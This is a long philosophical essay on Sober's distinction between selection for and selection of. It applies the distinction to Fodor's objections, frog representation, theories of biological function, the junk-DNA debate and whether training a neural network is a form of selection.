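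The theory is meant to explain why a trait is common now, and the objection mistakes this aim. The explanation is that the trait caused earlier organisms to leave more offspring, which inherited it. This explanation isn't empty, because it can be false, as it is for the thump and for any trait that spread by drift. Godfrey-Smith suggests leaving out the word "selection" if it still seems to imply that someone is choosing. We can give a complete account without it by saying that animals with a certain outer colour left more offspring because it hid them from predators, and that their inner colour became common because they passed it on as well.

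Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argue that there is no general theory of selection for. They accept that polar bears are white partly because white bears were better at escaping notice. But they call this natural history, a record of particular chains of causes, and deny that anything substantial unites it with the histories of giraffes' necks and spiders' webs. Sober replies that they overlook the possibilities between a single law for every adaptation and a collection of unrelated histories. Biologists have general models of sex ratios, foraging and cooperation, and each applies to many species. Sober has the better case, but even if he were wrong, there would still be a fact in each population about which traits improved fitness and which only accompanied them.

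### Traits that no change could separate

Fodor's hardest cases are traits that have never occurred apart. Suppose, in one of his examples, that every big tail a peahen has come across was also colourful. Natural selection, he argued, cannot distinguish her encounters with big tails from her encounters with colourful ones. But her eyes and brain may respond to size and not to colour. If so, there was selection for big tails, even if no peahen ever saw a big, dull one. A researcher could test this by making one. (Agents trained on goals that always coincide raise a similar question.)

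In 2007, Fodor asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied in the London Review of Books that we can tell by looking at other animals. Mountain hares change colour with the seasons, so camouflage helps them all year, while being white helps only when it provides camouflage. Separating the two properties requires changing the background. Dyeing the bears green, as Lewens suggested, would not work, because a green bear on snow is neither white nor well matched. Fodor later agreed that putting the bears in orange surroundings would distinguish the two, and said his complaint was only that the theory of natural selection did not distinguish them.

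In a world where snow is always white and nothing could make it any other colour, a bear that lives on the snow matches it if and only if the bear is white. No experiment could separate the two traits, but there can still be a fact about what was selected for, because more than one trait can be. A bear matches the snow because its fur is white, and it is hard to see because it matches. These are steps in one chain of causes, like a finch's deep beak and its ability to crack large seeds, so there was selection for both. Lewens reached the same conclusion about real polar bears.

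The biologist Jerry Coyne and Kitcher took a similar view in their letter to the London Review of Books. A change in a bear's DNA alters its proteins, which makes its fur paler, which hides it from its prey. Nobody has to decide which of these was selected for. They then imagined that, by accident, all and only the bears with the change had been born on a Thursday. Being born on a Thursday would be coextensive with having pale fur, but it would have played no part in the bears' success. It would therefore be wrong to say that it was selected for, even if there is no single right answer about what was.

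In their review, Block and Kitcher described a sieve that lets through balls with a radius of one inch, which are all blue, and holds back larger balls of other colours. There is a fact about whether the balls fell through because of their size or their colour, but not about whether they did so because of their radius or their diameter. No ball could have a different radius and the same diameter, even in thought, so these are two measures of one cause, rather than a cause and a trait that rides along with it.

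## Can the distinction choose between two descriptions of one trait?

Radius and diameter are clearly two measures of one cause, but other pairs of descriptions are harder to judge. The flies a frog eats are small, dark, moving and nutritious. Some philosophers of mind have used Sober's distinction to decide which of these properties the frog's visual system was selected for detecting.

### The frog and the fly

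When something small and dark passes a leopard frog at the right distance and speed, the frog shoots out its tongue and catches whatever is there. As Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains, the frog cannot tell a fly from a bee or a pellet. But where frogs evolved, enough of these moving things were flies for the habit to pay. (Frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers usually simplify the example by supposing that they eat only flies.)

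The question interests philosophers of mind because one family of theories holds that what a brain state represents depends on what the mechanism that produces it was selected for. If the mechanism in a frog was selected for detecting flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has mistaken it for a fly. If the mechanism was selected for detecting small, dark, moving things, the frog has made no mistake, even though it gets no food.

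Fodor argued in 1990, twenty years before *What Darwin Got Wrong*, that natural selection cannot determine which of two descriptions of a trait is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he supposed that the flies and the small, dark, moving things in a frog's surroundings are the same objects, so snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other.

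Several defenders of these theories replied with a pair of counterfactuals modelled on Sober's. If the small, dark, moving things had been pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved a system for detecting them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a system for detecting red triangles. In both cases, frogs detect flies if they detect anything, so these philosophers concluded that there was selection for detecting flies and not for detecting small, dark, moving things.

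But the same reasoning also counts against saying that the frog represents flies. If flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved a system for detecting whatever was food instead. Artiga says that Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro used this argument to conclude that the frog represents food, while Kim Sterelny used the same kind of argument to conclude that it represents a fly.

### The bear's coat

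Goode and Griffiths objected in 1995 that the argument applies to food too. If food had not enhanced fitness, frogs would have evolved a system for catching something that did, so the frog would represent "a fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga adds that the same would be true of every animal whose means of representing the world evolved by selection, so they would all represent the same thing all the time.

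To find the mistake, Goode and Griffiths considered the thick coat of a polar bear, which is both warm and heavy. The coat would have spread if it had been warm but not heavy, but not if it had been heavy but not warm. So it is a proper use of Sober's distinction to say that there was selection for warmth and that the weight merely came with it.

They then compared "warm" with "fitness-enhancing". A warm coat that did not enhance fitness would not have spread, but a coat that enhanced fitness without being warm would have. By the same test, there was selection for being fitness-enhancing and not for being warm. That is absurd, because the coat enhanced the bears' fitness by keeping them warm.

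Goode and Griffiths concluded that the test works only for properties at the same level of explanation. Warmth and weight are rival explanations of why the coat spread, but warmth and enhanced fitness are not, because warmth explains how the coat enhanced fitness. Artiga illustrates the idea with a toy that has a light sensor in place of holes and lets only red balls through. The toy selects for being red, and also for colour as opposed to size. A ball of any other colour fails to get through, so someone who tested "red" against "coloured" would wrongly conclude that there was selection only for being red.

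On this view, all the descriptions of the frog can be correct, each in its own branch of biology. A population geneticist might say that the frog detects fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects moving dots. Artiga objects that what the frog represents would then depend on the interests of whoever is describing it. This is a serious objection to a theory of representation but a weak one to a claim about selection, because the look of flies and their food value both affected whether frogs survived, and a biologist who mentions only one of these causes does not deny the other.

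### Do the descriptions belong to different levels?

Artiga agrees that Sober's test cannot compare "red" with "coloured", because the test requires two imagined cases, each with one property but not the other. A blue ball is coloured without being red, but no ball can be red without being coloured, so one of the two cases is impossible.

"Warm" and "fitness-enhancing" are not related in this way, since a coat can have either property without the other. The same is true of the descriptions of the frog's prey. Some small, dark, moving things are not flies, some food is neither small nor dark, and a fly could have been useless as food. The impossibility that rules out comparing "red" with "coloured" therefore does not apply to any of these, and Artiga concludes that Goode and Griffiths have not shown what is wrong with the frog argument.

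Artiga is right about the frog, but the coat example is less convincing. In a footnote, Artiga concedes that being fitness-enhancing is probably not the best example, because philosophers disagree about what kind of property fitness is. Jeler describes it as a "net" property, which sums the effects of all an organism's other traits on its reproduction. If so, a coat's contribution to fitness is the combined result of what its warmth and weight do in a given place, not a further feature of the coat.

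This makes it impossible to remove the contribution of a polar bear's warm coat to fitness without changing something else. One would have to make the Arctic hot, or give the coat some drawback that cancelled the benefit of its warmth. Goode and Griffiths were therefore right that "warm" and "fitness-enhancing" are not rivals. A simpler reason is that, by Sober's definition, selection for being fitness-enhancing would mean little more than that whatever enhances reproduction enhances reproduction.

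### What the test holds fixed

Artiga still thinks that the frog argument misuses Sober's distinction, but for another reason. To test the bear's coat, we change one of its properties, keep the climate and everything else the same, and ask whether the changed coat would still have spread. We do the same with Sober's toy when we change a ball and keep the discs and the shaking as they are.

The frog argument changes more than this, because it turns the flies into red triangles and also gives the frogs a new visual system that can detect them. If the frogs had kept their actual visual system, they would have missed the flies and probably died out. They would probably also have died out if the small, dark, moving things had been pellets. So if the frogs stay the same, the test gives no reason to prefer "fly" to "small, dark, moving thing".

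Artiga also allows us to leave the flies alone and change some other cause, such as a feature of the environment. The error is to change both a supposed cause and the outcome it is supposed to explain, here the frog's visual system. This is like arguing that size does not matter in Sober's toy because a different toy could have sorted the balls by colour.

Artiga thinks it very unlikely that the frog argument is still sound for some reason unrelated to Sober. Suppose flies nourish frogs because they contain certain proteins. If flies had lacked these proteins, frogs might have evolved to detect other animals that had them, but that would depend on whether those animals were poisonous, too fast or too big, and on how easily the frog's way of hunting could have evolved to suit them. It might have been easier for frogs to go on eating flies and adapt to digesting whatever proteins flies did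 contain.

If the frog argument were sound, these facts would help determine what frogs detect today. Whether a frog represents flies or proteins could depend on the running speed of an animal that no frog has ever eaten. Artiga finds this highly implausible and recommends giving up the argument, but not counterfactuals in general, since Sober's own test relies on them.

### Causes that work together

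We can apply Sober's test to the frog properly by keeping its eyes, tongue and stomach as they are and changing only the thing that goes past:

| | Nutritious | Not nutritious |
|---|---|---|
| Small, dark and moving | The frog snaps and is fed | The frog snaps and gets nothing |
| Too large, or not moving | The frog does not snap | The frog does not snap |

The frog gets a meal in only one of the four cases. Removing either property removes the benefit, as with two mutations that help a microbe only when it has both. Both properties therefore cause the frog's success, and neither merely rides along. Sober's distinction gives no way to choose one cause over another.

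The distinction can still exclude some descriptions. Suppose that every fly a frog ever ate also buzzed. A frog would see, catch and digest a silent fly just as well, so there was no selection for detecting things that buzz.

Causes can also follow one another in a chain, as a polar bear's white fur and its camouflage do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Karen Neander's example of antelopes whose haemoglobin changed shape and so took up more oxygen. This let them reach richer summer pasture on higher ground, so they survived and reproduced more. There was selection for the new haemoglobin because it did all of these things, so Sober's distinction cannot single out one of them.

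Unlike Fodor's difficulty, this one does not depend on flies and small, dark, moving things always occurring together. Even if many dark specks around a pond were inedible and much of the frog's food was pale, a successful catch would still have required prey that the frog could both see and digest.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, treats the descriptions of the frog as complementary parts of one explanation of why its ancestors did well. The frog detects small, dark, moving things in order to detect flies, and it detects flies in order to get food. Philosophers disagree about how to choose between the descriptions and about which answer a good theory should give. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that no single answer is right for an animal as simple as a frog.

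A more exact question sometimes makes the choice easier. Neander asks what the frog's visual system was selected for *responding to*. A pellet triggers it as well as a fly does, so it does not respond to nutritional value. There cannot have been selection for a response that no frog ever had, so Neander concludes that the system was selected for responding to small, dark, moving things.

This is a good answer to that question, but it does not mean that the food merely rode along. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. There was selection for the response because it brought in food, and "responds to small, dark, moving things" and "feeds the frog" describe two stages of the same process.

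In a later paper, *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga looks for a way to choose that does not rely on Sober. Artiga discusses dragonflies, which have neurons that fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction. The dragonfly then darts after the target and catches its prey about 95% of the time. It helped dragonflies that their prey was small, nutritious and free of poison, so all of these properties are causes. Artiga proposes that the neurons represent whichever property best explains why the others tend to occur together. Being a mosquito, for instance, might explain why something is both small and nutritious. Whether or not this is a good theory of representation, its criterion differs from selection for, since the properties it passes over also helped dragonflies survive.

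### When the test applies

These cases suggest that Sober's test can compare two properties only if each could occur without the other while the mechanism and the rest of the environment stayed the same. The mechanism is whatever does the sorting or responding, such as the discs in the toy or the frog's eyes and tongue. If the properties meet this condition, we can change each in turn and ask whether the original outcome would still have occurred.

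Traits that have always occurred together can still meet the condition, because it concerns what could happen, not what has happened. The heart's pumping and thumping meet it. "Red" and "coloured" fail it, as do "warm" and "fitness-enhancing". A polar bear's whiteness and its match with the snow also fail it, as long as the snow stays white.

Two properties can meet the condition and both be selected for. "Small, dark and moving" and "nutritious" meet it, and there was selection for catching things with both. If two properties fail the condition, it doesn't follow that either was a passenger. In the toy with the light sensor, a ball gets through because it is red, and being red is its way of being coloured.

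## Does a passenger have a function?

The theories that tie what a frog represents to what its visual system was selected for depend on a general account of biological function called the selected-effects theory. This is the historical account on which the heart's function is to pump blood. A passenger has no function on this theory, though it can have one or even several on Cummins's causal-role account.

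### The effect that explains the selection

Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defines the proper function of a trait as "the effect for which it was selected by natural selection". A proper function is what a trait is for, as opposed to anything else it happens to do. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rougher and wider definition. An item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and if it exists partly because they did it. An organ's function is then whatever its ancestors did that helped the genes for it to spread. (The philosopher Justin Garson has since extended the theory to selection among things that do not reproduce.)

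Both definitions leave out what the item does today, and Millikan accepts a surprising consequence. If molecules formed an exact double of a living person by chance, the double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart has no ancestors. Millikan compares such a heart to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even if they know what "gold" means.

A passenger has no function, however common it is, because none of its own effects explains why it spread. If the Duffy-null variant spread because it protects people from malaria, then protection is its function and lowering the neutrophil count is not, even though nearly everyone in West and Central Africa has the variant. If the low count began to protect people from some new disease, it would still have no function until selection had acted on that benefit.

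The definition needs the word "for". Without it, a trait's functions would be all of its effects that were selected, and making a noise would be a function of the heart, because there was selection of thumping as well as of pumping. Buller (1998) points out in *Etiological Theories of Function* that comparing the average fitness of the two traits wouldn't help, because coextensive traits always have the same average. The only reason making a noise isn't a function is that the noise did not cause animals to survive.

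### What a part contributes now

Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), starts from a different kind of explanation. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker and machine can do a simpler task, and the tasks fit together in a certain order. A worker's function is the task we mention to explain how the line makes cars. The worker may be able to do many other things, but those are not functions relative to that explanation.

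On this account, a part has the function of doing something if it can do it and a good explanation of what the whole system can do appeals to that ability. Functions are always relative to a capacity that someone wants to explain. If the monkeyflower's lethality allele was a pure passenger, it has no function on the selected-effects theory. But a botanist has to mention the allele to explain why the mine's plants have so few surviving offspring with certain plants from elsewhere. The allele's function relative to that capacity is to kill hybrid seedlings.

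Even the heart's thump can have a function. Cummins notes that "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong only because nobody normally explains anything by the noise. The statement would not sound odd if a psychologist explained some mental disposition by the heart's regular thumping.

This can seem to allow far too many functions. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that the human body also has the capacity to die of various diseases. Relative to the capacity to die of an infestation of liver flukes, which are parasitic worms, one function of the liver is to house the flukes.

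Cummins holds that an analysis is worth giving only to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts work together in a complicated way. Explaining the throbbing sound of the circulatory system by the throbbing sound of the heart does badly on all three counts. But Cummins admits that these criteria are a matter of degree, and they don't exclude the liver flukes, since dying of an infestation is quite a complicated process.

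Causal-role functions also disappear when a part breaks. By Cummins's definition, a part's function must be something it can do, so a heart too diseased to pump does not have the function of pumping. Millikan thinks this leaves out part of what we plainly mean by "function", namely that the diseased heart is failing to do what it is for. On the selected-effects theory, the heart still has its function because ancestral hearts pumped.

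Cummins gives a good example for the opposing view. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, perhaps because food was plentiful and there were no predators, biologists would still explain the structure of the wing by its role in flight. They would not need to know about the birds' fitness to do so.

I doubt that either side has to give up its notion of function. In a later paper, Millikan calls Cummins's notion equally legitimate and complains that other philosophers keep treating the two as rivals. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* had already suggested a way to distinguish them, which is that Cummins defines what it is to function *as* something. A rock can function as a paperweight without that being what it is for, and a passenger can function as a barrier between two populations in the same way.

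### Functions without rivals

Buller argues that there are two selected-effects theories, which he calls strong and weak. The strong theory requires past selection for the trait over some alternative. The weak theory requires only that the trait is hereditary and that earlier instances of it contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors. Buller identifies what a trait contributed by applying Cummins's method to only one capacity, the ancestors' ability to survive and reproduce.

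Useful traits that were never selected for have functions under Buller's weak theory but not under the strong theory. A step in sperm production may be essential, but there was no selection for it if no mutation ever produced an alternative, or if alternatives existed only in places with different conditions. Buller compares the second case to one person lifting a chair while another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor. The difference in results has nothing to do with their strength. A useful trait may also have spread by drift, or it may have been shared by all the competitors. If hearts of several designs competed but all had the same valves, there was selection for the winning design but not for the valves, even though the heart could not have pumped without them.

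Ordinary passengers, such as the thump and the lethality allele, have no function even on the weak theory, because they contributed nothing to their bearers' reproduction. A trait that never varied was not a passenger, since it could not have become more common.

The theories disagree about a passenger that does something useful but does it worse than its rival. Suppose an enzyme that digests starch has a fast version and a slow one. The gene for the slow version lies next to a new mutation that brings a large advantage, and it hitch-hikes with that mutation through the whole population. There was no selection for slow digestion over fast digestion. Still, the slow enzyme nourished every animal that had it, so on the weak theory its function is to digest starch. A defender of the strong theory can reach nearly the same verdict by arguing that there was presumably selection, long before, for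 having the enzyme at all, but this requires that some animals once lacked it.

The weak theory requires a trait to be hereditary, and Buller uses this requirement to answer the objection that the theory assigns functions to too many traits. A flying fish has to return to the water to live, and its weight brings it down, so weight contributes to its fitness. George Williams thought it absurd to call this a biological function, because gravity explains it completely. Buller answers that having weight is not hereditary in the required sense, since there can be no allele for weightlessness. A fish's particular weight, say 7.6 pounds, can be hereditary, and Buller is willing to give it a function if it affects how long the fish glides.

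The usual reason for saying that a trait has a function only if it was selected over rivals is that a function should explain why the trait is there. Buller replies that an animal has a heart because its ancestors' hearts kept them alive and the animal inherited the genes, and that selection explains only how common hearts are.

Neander had argued otherwise in 1995. Suppose a gene sequence changes from *abc* to *ABC* one mutation at a time, and selection spreads each new version through the population before the next mutation occurs. If *ABc* had stayed rare, the last mutation would probably have occurred in an organism without it, so selection made *ABC* much more likely to arise. Buller accepts that selection made *ABC* more likely to arise somewhere in the population, but says it did not make *ABC* more likely to arise in one particular organism rather than another.

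Buller may be right about individuals, but calling a trait a "passenger" explains why it became common in a population. Anyone who wants a trait's function to explain the same thing has a reason to keep the strong theory, but would then have to deny that the heart's valves have functions.

### Traits that change their status

Traits sometimes spread as side effects and become useful only later. Suppose every animal in a herd already has a passenger trait when a change in the climate makes it valuable. The trait can't become any more common. Griffiths quotes a version of Neander's definition in which the effect must have caused the genotype to increase its share of the gene pool. Under that definition, this trait could never acquire a function.

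Griffiths thinks that requirement is a mistake, and uses a standard model of fighting to show it. In a population where every animal retreats from a serious attack, a mutation makes some animals fight. Fighters do well while they are rare, because the others give way. As fighters become more common, they injure one another more often, until retreating works just as well as fighting and the proportions stop changing. From then on, some animals still retreat because retreating spares them injury. Avoiding injury is thus a function of retreating, one it acquired while becoming rarer.

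Griffiths asks instead why the trait has not disappeared. If mutation keeps producing animals without the former passenger, and these animals keep dying young, then selection is maintaining the trait, and its function is the benefit they lack. If no such mutants happen to arise, Griffiths still counts the benefit as a function, provided that selection would have acted had they arisen at the normal rate. On Buller's weak theory, the trait has a function as soon as it has helped some ancestors. These verdicts are all compatible with the trait having spread as a passenger, because selection for it began afterwards.

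A trait that was once selected for can also lose its use. Animals that live in caves often have small, poor eyes, inherited from ancestors that could see. Unlike the thump, these eyes are not passengers, because there was once selection for them, but nothing they do now maintains them.

According to Griffiths, a trait loses a function once it has gone without contributing to fitness in that way for as long as a useless trait would take to shrink noticeably. That time depends on the size of the population and how often relevant mutations occur. Sober's term "adaptation" has no such time limit, so a cave animal's eyes can still be an adaptation for seeing, although seeing is no longer their function.

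Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome, are harder to classify. An element that copies itself more often leaves more copies, whether or not it helps the organism, so there is selection for copying among the elements. Among organisms, though, a copy is a passenger, since it spreads only because its bearers reproduce for other reasons. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022) recounts how biologists found that repeated sequences fill a large part of the genomes of animals, plants and their relatives, and that much of this repeated DNA consists of transposable elements that probably do nothing for the organism.

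Buller discusses a similar case, the segregation distorter gene in fruit flies. In a male with one copy, the gene disables sperm that carry the other version, so 95–99% of the working sperm contain it. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. Disabling the other sperm explains why the gene persists, so by the plain selected-effects definition this is the gene's function. Godfrey-Smith objected that biologists do not talk that way, and added the condition that the trait must also have helped a larger system that contains it. Griffiths prefers to specify which system a function is for. Disabling sperm then has a function for the gene and none for the fly, just as the galls on an oak have a function for the wasps whose genes produce them and none for the tree. Griffiths's solution seems better because it recognizes both that the effect explains why the gene persists and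 that it does not help the fly.

### How much of human DNA has a function?

The human genome has nearly three billion letters, and only a small fraction of them specify proteins. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the ENCODE Project Consortium mapped where cells copy the rest into RNA, where proteins that control genes attach to it, and how cells package it. The consortium assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. According to *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014), reports that the project had refuted the existence of large amounts of useless DNA attracted wide media attention.

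The figure follows from a very permissive rule. The consortium counted a region as functional if any one of these maps included it, as *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) explains. But cells copy some DNA into RNA by accident, and proteins can attach to places where they have no effect. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) compares the rule to saying that, when a car hits a pedestrian, the function of the hood is to injure the pedestrian and the function of the pedestrian is to dent the hood.

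The 80% figure is not, strictly, a count of causal-role functions, though critics often describe it as one. Cummins requires that a part help to explain something the whole system can do, and a stray piece of RNA that the cell makes and then destroys may not help to explain anything the cell can do. Anyone applying his definition would first have to list the capacities to be explained, and the count would depend on that list.

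In *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues (2013) replied by defending the selected-effects definition. Selection seems to preserve less than 10% of the genome, so if 80% has a function, at least 70% of the genome must keep its function indefinitely without selection. That is hard to believe, because mutations occur throughout the genome and many will damage any function that depends on the exact sequence. Unless selection removes the damaged copies, they will accumulate until the function is gone.

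Biologists can also use this reasoning to measure the functional share. If a letter matters, individuals with a mutation there leave fewer offspring on average, so the letter changes more slowly over evolutionary time than one that doesn't matter. Biologists call such a letter constrained. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) reviews the estimates and adds a new one. The table compares them with the ENCODE figure.

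| What counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Any activity that ENCODE mapped | 80% of the genome |
| Letters preserved across species | 5–7% of the genome |
| The same, allowing for letters that matter in only some lineages | at least 8% of the genome |
| Letters under selection, judged partly by variation among living people | about 9% of the genome |
| Letters outside genes' protein-coding parts where a mutation can do harm (2025) | 9.0–9.2% of the noncoding genome |

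The estimates of constraint rose mainly because the early ones compared humans with other species. A DNA letter that matters in humans but not in mice looks unpreserved when the two are compared. Ward and Kellis, who estimated about 9%, found nearly half of the constrained DNA outside the regions that other species share. Critics pointed to flaws in their data and said they had not fully allowed for background selection, but the 2025 estimate was close to theirs. *Mutational Load* gives a wider range for the whole genome, 3–15%.

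These figures count individual letters, so they slightly underestimate how much DNA is functional. Some letters inside a working gene can change without altering the protein, and those letters may not be constrained. The figures also measure something slightly different from a history of selection. *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) distinguishes between all the effects that DNA has, the effects that help the organism now, and the effects that selection favoured in the past. Constraint comes closest to the second group. A passenger that has since become useful would show up as constrained, and it should count as functional on Griffiths's definition, because selection now maintains it.

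Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argue that it is circular to judge function by constraint. To tell whether a DNA letter changes slowly, biologists must compare it with DNA that changes freely, and they often use the remains of old transposable elements. If those remains have functions too, the comparison makes other functional DNA look free to change. Mattick and Dinger add that sequences controlling genes can change much more than protein-coding sequences and still work.

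The objection about circularity is fair, but a comparison that assumes nothing about transposable elements answers it. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) notes that much of the genome also evolves like the DNA letters within genes that can be replaced by any other letter without changing the protein. The paper treats junk as the null hypothesis, so anyone who claims a function for a stretch of DNA has to supply the evidence.

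Work on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* offers a more promising challenge. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* (2026) reports that selection removes most large changes to the worm's DNA, such as deletions, whether they fall inside genes or between them. Some DNA may therefore tolerate a change to any single letter but not a change in its length. For example, it might hold a gene's switch at the right distance from the gene. Such a spacer would have a function on the selected-effects theory, but a count of constrained letters would miss it. Nobody yet knows how much human DNA is like this. If there is a lot, the selected-effects figure will have to rise, though finding RNA copied from a region would still not show that the region has a selected-effects function.

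## In what sense does training an AI system select its parts?

On the selected-effects theory, a part has a function only if there was selection for something it does. The parts of a trained AI system can therefore have such functions only if training is a kind of selection. It is not obvious that it is, because most training adjusts a single system with no rivals or offspring.

### How training works

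Most current AI systems are neural networks. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, describe the basic design. A network consists of many simple units, called neurons, with connections between them. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a number called a weight, adds up the results along with another number called a bias, and puts the total through a fixed function *f*. Its output is

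*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

This output becomes an input to other neurons, and the last neurons produce the network's answer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They start at small random values, so an untrained network's answers are useless.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the desired ones, averaged over many examples. The usual method is gradient descent. For each parameter, a computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

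new value = old value − η × gradient.

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the steps. If the loss would rise steeply as a parameter increased, the parameter goes down by a relatively large amount. If a small change in the parameter would not affect the loss, the parameter stays the same. The computer repeats this many times, usually with a different random sample of examples at each step.

### Selection without a population

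Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require a population of individuals that differ, and a single network is not a population. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that a process can produce adaptations without a population. Arthur's conditions are that a system's features vary randomly over time, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

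Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on a particular phrase. If each correct letter stayed in place, the same person would need about ten minutes, even if the letters had to come up in order. There is only one lock and nobody copies it, yet it ends up in a state that chance alone would almost never produce.

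Shaking Sober's toy sorts the balls without changing them, so the process is not cumulative in Arthur's sense. The toy can still illustrate selection for size, which requires only that size cause the result. Sober's distinction therefore does not depend on whether a process is cumulative.

According to Arthur, gradient descent meets the conditions for selection. The parameters vary randomly because each step uses a random sample of examples. They change quickly when the loss is far from its minimum and slowly when it is close, so states with low loss last longer. The steps are small, so each state resembles the one before.

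One objection is that the variation isn't random, because the gradient steers it towards improvement. Arthur replies that selective breeding is biased too, and that including biased searches does little harm. But breeders have to wait for useful mutations, and they discard many animals that lack them. Gradient descent is much less like natural selection than breeding is, because it calculates the improvement before making the change and normally discards nothing.

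Persistence through training is a poor sign that a parameter's value is useful. Training never changes a parameter that has no effect on the loss, so that parameter's value lasts at least as long as one that training has adjusted perfectly.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, place the variation in the random starting values instead. On this view, gradient descent strengthens the patterns of weights that happen to reduce error and weakens the rest, and no new variation arises afterwards. That would make training more like a sieve than like Arthur's lock, except that training changes every parameter that affects the loss, while a sieve doesn't change the balls.

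The closest match to natural selection is reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the responses that earn a reward. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) considers a simple learner that chooses each response with a probability proportional to its weight. Rewarding a response increases its weight. If the learner has two responses, and *A* has three times the weight of *B*, it gives *A* three times out of four, as often as an animal picked at random would behave in way *A* if three quarters of its population did. Grzankowski and colleagues treat the weights as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness, so much the same mathematics describes the learner and the population.

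This formal connection holds for a learner whose responses have separate weights. But in a neural network, many responses depend on the same parameters, so strengthening one can change others.

### Being kept instead of copied

Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a part can acquire a function without being copied, as long as something it did caused it to be retained over its rivals. Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection through which a nerve cell acts on another cell. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does. The connections compete, and the survivor's function is whatever it did that caused it to survive.

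Experiments on kittens suggest similar competition in the brain. If a kitten cannot see through one eye from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if the kitten cannot see through either eye, so disuse alone cannot explain the loss. The active connections must somehow displace the inactive ones.

Garson argues that people accept the selected-effects theory because it explains why a part is there and how it can malfunction. Retention over rivals explains both equally well, he argues, so requiring the part to have been copied is arbitrary.

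The standard objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness has a function in rocks. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, which scattered rocks do not. Critics then pointed to rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain. Garson now requires that the members use the same resources and so affect one another's ability to use them. Animals around a pool of water meet this condition, but colliding rocks do not.

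*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023) objects that retention explains only how one individual lasted longer, not how a trait spread through a population. Retention does differ from natural selection in this way, but nothing spreads within a single network, and researchers usually want to know why training left a particular part in place.

It is less clear that a network's parameters compete with one another. Garson says that a synapse gains no new function when it grows stronger merely because the two cells it joins are often active together, since nothing competes with it. Adjusting a weight may look similar, except that parameters share one limited thing, the error that remains to be corrected. Suppose a network's answer is 2*a* + *b*, the right answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. The answer is twice as sensitive to *a*, so each step moves *a* twice as far as *b*. Training ends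 with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2, so *a* supplies 0.8 of the answer and *b* supplies 0.2. If *a* had been fixed at 0, *b* would have grown to 1.

One could therefore extend Garson's theory to parameters by treating the error as their common resource. The theory would fit them imperfectly, because *b* ends up smaller than it might have been, whereas the losing synapses disappear.

Sober's distinction is useful here whether or not training counts as "selection". Training may have produced a feature because the feature lowered the loss, or only because it came with something else that did. How a feature can accompany one that lowers the loss depends on whether the process copies whole systems or adjusts a single system.

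### When whole systems are copied

Genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection in a computer, do have populations. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes how they work. Each candidate solution is a string of 0s and 1s. The program scores every string, makes extra copies of those with high scores and discards those with low ones. It then flips a few bits at random, as in mutation, and swaps stretches between pairs of strings, as in recombination. The bits in a high-scoring string spread together, whether or not they contributed to its score, until a swap separates them.

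Mitchell and her co-authors tested this on strings of 64 bits, in a population of 128. They divided each string into eight blocks of eight bits and gave it 8 points for every block of all 1s. A string also earned 16 points for completing certain pairs of neighbouring blocks, 32 for completing either half, and 64 for completing the whole string. The algorithm took 590 generations on average to find the string of all 1s with these bonuses and 427 without them, although the researchers had expected the bonuses for pairs and halves to act as stepping stones.

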